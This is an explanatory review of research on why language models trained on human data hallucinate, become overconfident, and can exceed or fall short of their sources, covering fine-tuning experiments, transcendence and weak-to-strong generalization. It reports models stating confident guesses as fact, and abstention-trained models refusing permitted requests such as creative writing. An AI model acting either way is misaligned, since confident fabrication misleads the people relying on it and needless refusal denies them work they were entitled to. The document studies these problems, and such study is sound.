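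The next example has five slot machines. The best one pays out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator with no idea which is best starts with machine 3. If it treats this choice as an expert's, its probability that machine 3 is the best jumps from 20% to 60% before any result. If the machine then pays nothing, the probability falls only to 33%, when it should be 8%. In two of three simulated runs of 20 plays, an imitator that updated this way mostly played one wrong machine. In three runs with the correct formula, the imitator ended up on the best machine each time.

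The words a language model has already written correspond to the chosen box. If the model has sampled "polynomial" as the running time of Babai's algorithm, it will tend to continue like an expert who had good reason to write that. It may well add that graph isomorphism is therefore in P. The reader then has two false claims that seem to support each other but come from the same guess.

Ortega and colleagues also derive the equivalence in Gao's argument, but use it differently. An agent that draws a guess at θ and acts as the expert would if the guess were true is using Thompson sampling, a respected method of exploring when the agent sees the results of its actions and learns from them. On their account, guessing does no harm if the agent doesn't count its own guess as evidence. But in question answering, the person asking usually can't tell the model whether it was right, so the guess goes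 uncorrected.

Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew, and large when those observations are ambiguous and the model can't gather more. Training on recorded demonstrations is generally not enough to fix the problem, because the model needs to learn what the expert would do after the model's own actions, and a recording only shows what followed the expert's actions.

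### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Fine-tuning turns a base model into an assistant through a shorter, later stage of training on example questions and answers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to this stage in a 2023 talk that The Decoder reported. He treated the base model as a store of facts and fine-tuning as teaching it how to use them. Training on a question about the genre of Star Wars teaches the model to give correct answers if the base model already has that fact. But if the base model has never come across *Solo*, training it to give the title of the film about Han Solo teaches it to produce a title whether or not it has one.

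Schulman's argument also applies in reverse. According to The Decoder's summary, training on incorrect answers can teach a model to withhold information. "I don't know" is an incorrect answer when the model does know, so training on it can have this effect. The people who write the examples can't easily avoid either mistake, because they don't know what the model knows. Schulman predicted that small models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more for the same reason.

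The early experiments are now mostly of historical interest, but their designs are still in use. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on simple factual questions. They counted a fact as unknown if the base model never produced it in 170 attempts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the unknown facts did little harm if training stopped early. With longer training, accuracy on new questions fell. In the most extreme case, a model fine-tuned only on unknown facts dropped from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions the base model had answered reliably. Accuracy also fell on types of question not in the training examples, which Gekhman and colleagues took as a sign that the model had learned to answer without relying on what it knew.

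*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) examines what form the guesses take. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with four options. In one version, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, equally often, while the answers to familiar questions were spread over all four letters. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model's probabilities came to 50% B and 50% C. They explain this as a "blind guess", since a model that can't work out a training example can still improve its score by learning which answers such examples usually have. If those answers are detailed and confident, the model's guesses will also be detailed and confident.

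Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this account in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They repeated the basic experiment on a small Qwen model, whose accuracy on facts it already knew peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as it learned new ones. If the cause were a general habit of answering without knowledge, the kind of new fact shouldn't matter much. To test this, they taught the model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had names that resembled those of real cities, such as Bergadena, while others had random codes.

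| New facts | Loss of accuracy on known facts, city-like names | Loss of accuracy on known facts, random codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10.3 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000,000 | 39 points | at most 4 points |

The model learned the new facts completely in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. This may not be the only cause, because *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Kaplan and colleagues also prevented most of the damage by using a penalty to keep the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of itself. With the penalty, the model lost only about 2 points and still learned the new facts.

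This is good evidence against a purely behavioural explanation of why models lose facts they had. It is less informative about Gao's and Schulman's main concern, which is what a model does with a question it could never answer. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that in *Stick to What You Know*. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on three sets of answers that differed in how many of the factual claims the base model already knew. Each set included the same 302 refusals to answer. They then asked for short biographies of 500 people.

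| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | Claims in the rest that Wikipedia supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge refused often. This fits Schulman's account well. The results for 50% and 0% are nearly the same, though, which suggests that a moderate share of unknown claims is enough to cause most of the harm. The training answers in the 100% set also contained somewhat more claims each, and the experiment didn't control for this difference.

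### Confidence in their own answers

Fine-tuned assistants are more accurate than base models but worse calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On average, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. Putting the questions in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points of calibration error. The increase varied a lot between models. Calibration error rose from 6% to 11% in the larger Llama model and from 6% to 42% in the smaller Gemma.

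The team then asked each fine-tuned model how confident it was in a given answer, showing the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as something the user had said. The models were more confident in "their own" answers by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on how they expressed confidence. The team had used all four options for every question, so the models had not chosen these answers, and labeling an answer as the model's own was no evidence that it was right. Presenting a model's answer as the user's made the model's stated confidence better calibrated.

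These findings resemble the self-delusions that Ortega and colleagues described, but they don't show that imitation is the cause. Fine-tuned assistants are also trained on human preferences, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work that traces overconfidence to the reward models used in that training, which tend to give higher scores to confident answers. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the leading models of late 2026.

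Tests give developers another reason to reward confident guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the evaluations on popular leaderboards and found that nearly all of them mark answers only as right or wrong. Just one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. Under right-or-wrong marking, a model that always states its leading candidate scores 50% on questions like the Babai example, while a model that says it doesn't know scores zero.

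The problem persists in more capable models. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that don't exist, notes that earlier studies found the failure to abstain across model sizes and families. One of those studies found that training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. PhantomBench's own results suggest that how a model handles invented concepts reliably predicts how it handles rare real ones.

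### Fitting "I don't know" to what the model knows

If demonstrations cause trouble because they depend on facts the model lacks, developers can test what the base model knows and make "I don't know" the target answer for questions it can't answer correctly.

Kang and colleagues ran the most informative comparison, using trivia questions. They trained one model to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions and to answer familiar ones. They trained another on just as many "I don't know" answers, but didn't match these to what it knew. On new questions, the matched model said "I don't know" more often as the questions became less familiar. The unmatched model said it about equally often regardless of familiarity, so it withheld answers it knew. This is also the best evidence for the reverse of Schulman's argument. What a model learns from examples of "I don't know" depends on whether they match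 what it knows.

Gekhman and colleagues tried the remedy on training data in which half of the facts were unknown. They reported accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer, which was 61.8% however long they trained it. Multiplying by the share of questions it answered gives the results per 100 questions:

| Target answer for unknown facts | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
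| The true answer | Stopped early | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| The true answer | Continued to the end | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | Continued to the end | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With early stopping, the remedy avoided about 35 wrong answers but also lost about 7 right ones. That is worthwhile unless a right answer does more than five times as much good as a wrong one does harm.

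The trade-off was worse in longer texts. Becker and colleagues split training answers into individual claims and asked the base model several differently worded questions about each. They then rewrote the answers without the claims it couldn't recall consistently, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little remained. In the biography test, refusals rose from 4 to 252 out of 500. Supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, and the reported percentages imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. The method therefore avoided fewer than three unsupported claims for each supported claim it lost.

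Most of the refused biographies were of people about whom the ordinary fine-tuned model made things up, so the refusals were mostly justified. But some refusals were plainly wrong. On a separate instruction-following test, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, and most of those 30 asked for creative writing, which doesn't require knowing any particular fact. Becker and colleagues also tested it on questions about invented things. It refused 66% of the unanswerable ones, up from 44% after ordinary fine-tuning, but a larger share of its refusals were to answerable questions than after ordinary fine-tuning.

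*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) reports the same two errors in models that have learned to abstain, which can refuse too much or go on hallucinating. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that the ability to abstain transfers poorly to new subjects and that later fine-tuning can erode it. Part of the reason may be that the labels describe what one model knew at one time, while its knowledge changes with further training.

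Even a perfect fit would not change the tone of the remaining answers. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, 38% of the answers the model still gave were wrong, and nothing in their wording distinguished them from the correct ones. "I don't know" sorts questions into two groups, but knowledge comes in degrees. A model that gives three candidate answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 must either state one of them flatly or say that it doesn't know. If it says it doesn't know, the reader never sees a candidate that is right half the time. Schulman therefore suggested using examples to teach models how to express uncertainty, and reinforcement learning, which rewards results, to teach them when to express it.

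## The imitation ceiling when the model knows more

A model that knows more than the people it learned from cannot use its extra knowledge if it must reproduce their probabilities exactly. Some researchers have concluded more broadly that training on human behaviour limits what a model can achieve, but several other ways of learning from human data avoid this limit. One of them also makes the model more confident in people's mistakes.

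### The argument for a ceiling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, compared several ways to make an AI system do what its users intend, and favoured training it on people's judgments of results. They doubted that imitation could compete in the long run, because even a perfect imitator "can only perform as well as the source it is imitating". The one exception they allowed was that an imitator can outperform people by doing what they do faster and more consistently.

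In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues put the ceiling much higher. They proposed using a language model purely as a predictor, for example by asking it what a researcher would have written a year into a project. The limit is then whatever "any conceivable human or group of humans could do", which they think might include anything that highly capable people could accomplish together in about five years under perfect conditions. This is partly a safety rule rather than a limit on the model's knowledge. They would avoid asking for work that no humans could have produced, because the model will then tend to predict what an AI system would write, and that system might be dangerous.

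Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important areas. One reason is that human data don't contain theorems and discoveries that people have yet to make. Another is that a model inherits people's errors. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People replaced these views by running experiments and observing the results. Silver and Sutton think AI systems must do the same or become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

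Applied to imitation, the argument has three premises.

1. Training on human data teaches a model to give each answer as often as people give it.
2. When people use the model, it answers in those proportions.
3. Answers in those proportions are no better on average than the best person's answers.

So a model trained on human data can't do better than the best person it learned from.

### What matching people costs

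Suppose people judge the same 100 claims as Anna and Ben and say 60% every time, as Anna did. The model can sort the claims into the same halves as Ben, one 90% true and the other 30% true. It can either match people's 60% or report its own probabilities.

| Claims | True | Brier score if it says 60% | Brier score if it reports its own probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half | 45 of 50 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
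| Second half | 15 of 50 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| All | 60 of 100 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

In the first half, for example, saying 60% scores 0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.18, and saying 90% scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

Matching people raises the model's average squared error by 0.09 in both halves, because its probability is 0.3 away from the human one and 0.3² = 0.09. This increase is the variance of the model's probabilities around the human one. It is larger when the model has more information that people lack. If the halves had been 100% and 20% true, the increase would have been 0.16. These figures assume that the model's own probabilities are calibrated.

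A calibration test wouldn't reveal the loss, since people said 60% and 60% of the claims were true. But the loss would matter to someone who had to decide which claims to believe. If they followed the human view, they would believe all 100 claims and be right on 60. If they followed the model's own probabilities, they would believe the first half, reject the second, and be right on 45 + 35 = 80.

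### When an imitator can't beat its best source

A model trained only to imitate sometimes outperforms every source it was trained on. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named this phenomenon in *Transcendence*, but they first proved a version of the ceiling. Suppose each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question in the training data. A perfect imitator then gives each answer the average of the experts' probabilities for it. If one expert is right 70% of the time and another 50%, the imitator is right 60% of the time. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the imitator never beats the best expert.

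The proof also assumes that the model draws its answers at random from the probabilities it learned, and that the experts' answers cover the questions it will be asked. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways around the result, each of which drops one of these assumptions.

| Route | How the model gets ahead | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denoising | It gives the most common answer, which removes individual mistakes | People who make different mistakes |
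| Selection | It learns each subject mainly from those who know it | People who write mostly about what they know |
| Generalization | It combines facts that no single person knows | Enough examples of how such facts fit together |

### Denoising and the chess experiment

Denoising relies on temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible answers. At a temperature of 1, the model draws each answer with the probability it learned. At a lower temperature τ, the usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model learned probabilities of 60% and 40% for two answers, the first rises to 69% at τ = 0.5 and 98% at τ = 0.1. Near zero, the model always gives its likeliest answer, which for a model that imitates people is the answer most people gave. Low temperature therefore works like a majority vote, and the model no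 longer answers in the proportions it learned.

This works even with a single expert. Suppose an expert knows which of ten answers is right but picks one at random half the time, and so is right 55% of the time. A model that imitates this expert perfectly gives the right answer a probability of 55% and each wrong one 5%, so at low temperature it is always right. The same happens with two experts who each know a different half of the questions and guess on the rest. Each is right 55% of the time, and averaging their probabilities again gives 55% for the right answer and 5% for each wrong one.

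Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained small language models on lists of moves from games that people had played on the website Lichess. The models were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers trained each model only on games by players rated up to a certain level, then rated it by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

| Highest player rating in training | Model's rating at near-zero temperature |
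| --- | --- |
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | Not clearly above 1500 |

The first two models clearly outplayed everyone they had learned from. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that weak players often play reasonably until one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to near zero raised the share of its moves that Stockfish ranked best from 23% to 30%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but most of the gain came from relatively few positions.

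The third result shows the limit of denoising. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a noisy player rated 2000. As support, they found that players' moves in the same position varied less in the datasets with higher caps. However, they could measure this only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game. Two different caps both led to a rating of about 1500, so the limit may also come partly from how much such a small network can learn from lists of moves.

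Abreu and colleagues tested denoising on facts. They invented a network of people, places and other entities, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about the rest, with errors drawn separately for each expert. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was about the same as a single expert's. The correct answer can be the most common one even when only 20% of the experts give it, because the wrong answers are spread over many alternatives. On a yes-or-no question, most of the same experts would have given the same wrong answer.

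Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors from human play is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

### Learning each subject from those who know it

Abreu and colleagues point out that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions. A majority vote can't remove those, but selection sometimes can, when people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 40% of the time in the other's, or 65% overall. If both write equally often about both fields, a perfect imitator is also right 65% of the time. If each writes 80% of the text about their own field, the imitator is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% of the time in either field. It then beats both of them overall at a temperature of 1, so the premise that the best person's answers are at least as good as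 the imitator's is false here.

For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence at a temperature of 1 requires

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r is how well an expert does on a question and g is the share of the training text on that question that the expert wrote. In other words, whoever knows more about a question must also tend to write more about it. In the example, the product is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 in both fields.

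In their simulations, individual experts knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model still became almost perfectly accurate if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. It did worse as they wrote more about other things. Shared misconceptions motivate this route, but the simulations appear to have drawn each expert's errors separately, so they provide little evidence of how well selection overcomes an error that nearly everybody makes.

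Selection also means that a model can match its training text without matching what most people believe. Suppose 60% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most texts that name the capital come from reference works, schools and people who live in the state, so perhaps 95% of them name Harrisburg. A model that reproduces the proportions in the text will usually be right even though most people are wrong. Conversely, the model will usually be wrong even though most people are right when believers in a false claim write most of the text about it, as may happen with a conspiracy theory that experts find too silly to discuss.

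### Combining what different people know

Generalization is the most important route for a model that knows more than people, because it can lead to answers nobody has given. One person may know where a composer was born, and another may know who governs that town. Neither can say who governs the composer's birthplace, but a model that has learned both facts might. In that case the model has no proportions of human answers to learn, so the first premise fails.

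Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on such facts about invented entities. It learned the single facts almost perfectly, but answered only 34% of the questions that required combining facts from two experts. Simple shortcuts, such as naming whichever entity most often appeared with the second relation, would have scored 20%. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of combined facts in the training data. Training on more varied wordings of the single facts raised accuracy to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%.

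These results show that models can combine knowledge, but they also suggest a calibration problem. A model that is right nearly every time on single facts and about a third of the time on combinations would be badly overconfident about the combinations if it stated them as confidently as the single facts. The model can't learn the right level of confidence from its sources, since none of them wrote about the combinations.

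### Predicting people can require more than they know

The first premise also understates how hard imitation is. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose someone posts a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The writer only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict the 89. Nobody, including Yudkowsky, expects a language model to factor very large numbers this way, but its training score would keep improving if it could.

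In the previous section, the model could only guess what the writer knew. When it can work out the missing fact from the information it has, training rewards it for doing so.

Some human text also records what happened rather than what people believed. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the examples of results sections in scientific papers and news reports of events that nobody could have predicted. A model scores best on such text by predicting the actual result, even if every expert expected a different one. Training on records of outcomes therefore pushes a model toward calibration to the truth rather than toward the human view, as training on opinions does. The push is imperfect because journals and newspapers choose which results to publish.

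Yudkowsky also distinguishes making errors from predicting them. An actor who plays you on stage and can guess exactly which mistakes you will make isn't necessarily as mistaken as you are. Similarly, a model could have learned both that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania and that a certain kind of writer will say Philadelphia. If it imitates that writer, it will write Philadelphia, so the ceiling would limit its answers but not what it has learned.

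Commenters on the essay disputed how much follows from this. One objected that a model trained on a prediction task isn't necessarily a predictor in any deeper sense. Others rejected the essay's claim that the task is harder than "being an actual human", since people also face tasks that no one performs perfectly. Defenders read the essay as claiming only that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. That claim is sound, and it answers the argument that a model must stop at human level because humans wrote the data. It doesn't show how far a real network, with limited size and limited computation per word, will get.

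Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, cites evidence that language models are much better than humans at predicting the next word of a text. He also notes that they train on far more text than anyone could read, which gives them more information to combine.

### Feedback and experience

The other reason Bowman gives for models outperforming people is reinforcement learning from human judgments, because people can reward a good answer they couldn't have written. Leike and colleagues relied on the same idea when they assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it.

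Silver and Sutton think this approach has a ceiling as well. If an expert rates an answer without seeing its results, the model can't discover a better answer that the expert underrates. For example, a rater who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will mark down a model that says it isn't. They propose rewarding results instead, since a person who has eaten a cake can give better feedback on the recipe than an expert who has only read it.

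Each view is plausible for different kinds of task. Leike and colleagues themselves give yes-or-no questions as a case where evaluating is no easier than answering, unless the model also has to explain its answer. The same is true of a probability given without an explanation. A rater who doesn't know whether the claim is true can't tell whether 90% was a better answer than 60%, and will probably prefer whichever is closer to their own estimate. So human ratings seem likely to pull the model's probabilities back toward human ones, while scoring against outcomes would not.

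Mathematics shows what learning from results can add. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, a system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error. It used a proof-checking program to identify which proofs worked, and the checker's result doesn't depend on whether any mathematician expected the theorem to be true. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

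It is still unclear whether human data alone could take a model as far. The disproofs that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 don't settle the question, since leading models are also trained with reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton's historical example may also be too pessimistic, because old records can contain evidence against the views of the people who wrote them. By 1859, astronomers had established that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, more than fifty years before general relativity explained why. A model trained on their records would have learned about the anomaly as well as the theory, though explaining the anomaly would have been much harder.

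### What low temperature does to confidence

Lowering the temperature makes a model more confident as well as more accurate. On a yes-or-no question, it has the same effect as extremizing, except that it raises the probabilities to the same power on every question, whether or not people's errors are independent.

Suppose people split 60 to 40 in favour of yes on two questions, again with invented numbers. The first is whether 17 × 24 is more than 400. People work this out in their heads and make different mistakes, so suppose the majority is right on 98% of such questions. The second is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, where most people make the same mistake. At a temperature of 0.1, the model's 60% for yes becomes 98% in both cases.

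| Why 60% of people say yes | How often yes is right | Brier score at 60% | Brier score at 98% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most get it right and the rest slip independently | 98% | 0.164 | 0.020 |
| Most share a false belief | 0% | 0.360 | 0.960 |

A model that matches people is far too unsure about the multiplication. Lowering the temperature corrects this almost perfectly, but it also turns a mild error about Philadelphia into a nearly certain one. In a mixed set of such questions, the lower temperature improves the score by 0.144 on each question like the multiplication and worsens it by 0.600 on each question like the Philadelphia one, so the overall score gets worse once shared errors account for more than about 19% of the questions.

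Low temperature also hides doubt that a user could otherwise discover by repeating the question. At a temperature of 1, a model that matches people would say 40 times in 100 that Philadelphia isn't the capital, but at 0.1 it would say so only about twice.

The model could avoid this by giving its most likely answer and reporting the original 60% next to it. The 60% would then correctly describe how people divide on both questions, but as a probability that the answer is right, it would be much too low for the multiplication and much too high for Philadelphia. No adjustment based only on the 60/40 split can fix both, because both questions have the same split. The model needs some other information, such as a calculator's result or knowledge of which texts about state capitals are reliable.

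### The ceiling that survives

If a model must give every claim the same probability as people do, it gets the same Brier score as they do, whatever else it has learned. This doesn't depend on any of the three premises, because forecasters who state identical probabilities always get identical scores. In the example of the 100 claims, the score stays at 0.24 even if the model has a proof or disproof of each one.

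This limit is set by the group's combined view, which can be more accurate than its best member's. Suppose experts always answer yes-or-no questions with complete certainty, each is right 60% of the time, and on every question 60% of them are right. Each expert has a Brier score of 0.40. A model that matches the group assigns 60% probability to the right answer on every question and scores 0.4² = 0.16. It does much better than any of the experts only by matching their combined view. Zhang and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to answers drawn at random, and here the model states its probabilities.

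Training on human data doesn't impose the same limit unless the developer also requires the model to match people. The chess models learned only from human games, and two of them beat every player whose games they had seen. A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can also outperform the weaker model, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. In both cases the model does better by departing from the answers it was given, so a developer who corrected every departure would remove the improvement along with the mistakes.

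## Training a stronger model on weaker labels

Researchers need the true answers to measure how much a stronger model gains by departing from its labels. When the labels come from people and the model is more capable than they are, usually nobody has those answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) got around this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by replacing the people with a small language model. The small model was less capable than the large one trained on its labels, but the researchers had the true answers.

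### Three training runs

For each task, the team at OpenAI trained three models.

1. They fine-tuned a small model on true answers and had it label new examples. This model was the supervisor.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect labels.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered:

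(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with true answers − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the model trained on true answers 90%, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap. A student that copied every label would be right 60% of the time and recover none of it.

Training rewards the student only for agreeing with its supervisor, so it isn't obvious that the student should do any better than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues thought it might, because a large model has already learned a great deal from text. The labels then only have to indicate which task to do, and labels with many mistakes may be good enough for that.

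The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The team tested them on three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and science, converted to yes-or-no questions. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred, so the "true answer" was itself a human opinion.

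| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on the supervisor's labels |
| --- | --- |
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. In chess, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. Some of those with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning.

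The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. A student's rate of agreement with its supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70 questions in 100 and the student agrees with it on 85, they must share at least 15 mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, before it had seen all the examples once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the true answers.

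One experiment suggests that the students contained more information than their answers showed. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict the true answers. The probes averaged 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after it had been fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true answers. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the right answers easier to extract, and the probes were noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers.

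### Rewarding the student for keeping its answer

To reduce the copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that they call an auxiliary confidence loss. Let s be the student's probability for "yes" and w the supervisor's. Let ŝ be the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. The objective is

L = (1 − α) · CE(s, w) + α · CE(s, ŝ),

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for differing from a target. The first term rewards agreement with the label, and the second rewards the student for being confident in the answer it already leans toward. Together they have the same effect as training on a single target:

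(1 − α)w + αŝ.

Suppose the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of 30% and the student assigns it 80%. In plain training the target is 30%, which pushes the student to switch its answer to "no". With α = 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 82.5%, so training keeps the student's answer at "yes" and raises its confidence slightly. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the labels have the most influence while the student is learning what the task is.

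The method helped most when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student, where it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few settings its answers matched the truth more often than they matched its training labels. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain training.

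The formula gives the same target whether the student or the label is right. In the example, the target is 82.5% even if "yes" is false. The method works when the student is mostly right where it disagrees with its labels, and otherwise it reinforces the student's mistakes.

The rounding also discards how sure the student was. A student that starts at 60% gets the same target as one that starts at 80%, as long as both round to "yes". The nearly 80% result measures accuracy, not whether the students' probabilities were calibrated. The rounding rule also set its threshold so that half the examples in each batch counted as "yes", which suited the datasets because the team had balanced them. Someone with a real set of open questions usually wouldn't know what share of them are true.

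### Why fitting wrong labels can reduce error

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student must do better than its supervisor. Write w, s and y for the numbers that the supervisor, the student and the truth assign to an input. Let D be the average squared difference between any two of these over all inputs. The misfit is D(s, w), the disagreement that remains after training. The theorem is

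D(s, y) ≤ D(w, y) − D(s, w).

The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit. The proof treats training as a projection onto the set of functions the student could learn, so the student ends up with the function closest to the labels.

1. Start at s and move a small fraction t of the way toward the truth y. If the student can learn both s and y, and can also learn any mixture of two functions it can learn, then it could have learned this new function too.
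2. The new function can't be closer to the labels than s, because s was the closest. So D(s, w) + 2t · E[(s − w)(y − s)] + t² · D(s, y) ≥ D(s, w), where E is the average over inputs.
3. Subtract D(s, w), divide by t, and let t shrink to zero. This leaves E[(s − w)(y − s)] ≥ 0.
4. Since y − w = (y − s) + (s − w), the supervisor's error is D(w, y) = D(s, y) + D(s, w) + 2E[(s − w)(y − s)]. The last term is at least zero, which gives the theorem.

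Geometrically, the supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student, so the side from the supervisor to the truth is the longest.

Ben's two piles of 50 claims from earlier were 90% true and 30% true. Suppose the student can learn only one probability for each pile, while the supervisor also varies its labels within each pile for no good reason.

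| Claims | How often true | Supervisor's label | Student after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First pile, 25 claims | 90% | 100% | 80% |
| First pile, other 25 | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Second pile, 25 claims | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Second pile, other 25 | 30% | 10% | 30% |

The student learns the average label in each pile. The supervisor's mean squared error, measured against the true frequencies, is 0.045, and the student's is 0.005. The difference equals the misfit, 0.04.

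The student has removed the supervisor's arbitrary variation but kept its tendency to rate the first pile 10 points too low. More labels from the same supervisor wouldn't correct this bias. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly proves, within its own framework, that training on weak labels doesn't converge on the truth.

### What the theorem assumes

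Charikar and colleagues assume nothing about the supervisor, but they make three assumptions about the student. The functions it can learn must form a convex set, meaning the student can also learn any mixture of two of them. The truth must be among those functions, which they call realizability, and the student must find the best possible fit to unlimited labels.

The set is convex if the developer retrains only the last linear layer of a network, a common practice. It generally isn't convex when training changes the whole network, so the theorem doesn't directly explain the GPT-4 results. Charikar and colleagues found that the gain matched the misfit almost exactly in their own tests on artificial and real data.

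A second theorem relaxes the other two assumptions. If the student's best possible error is ε instead of zero, the guarantee weakens by an amount proportional to √ε, with further terms that shrink as the number of labels grows. Because of the square root, even a small ε can weaken the guarantee a lot. An ε of 0.01 gives a √ε of 0.1, which would exceed the misfit in the example unless the constant multiplying it were small.

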